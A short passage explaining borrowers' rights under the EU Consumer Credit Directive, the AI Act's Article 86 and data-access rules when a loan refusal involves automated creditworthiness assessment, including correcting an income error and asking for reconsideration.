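The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, reduces this problem for consumer loans. A borrower can request an explanation and a human review whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if an underwriter also took part. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act can also cover decisions that a person made using the software's output.

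In both the EU and Britain, the applicant can also ask to see the personal data the bank holds and have mistakes corrected, however the bank made its decision. Here, that request would reveal the income error. Correcting it doesn't automatically reverse the refusal, so the applicant would still need to ask the bank to reconsider.
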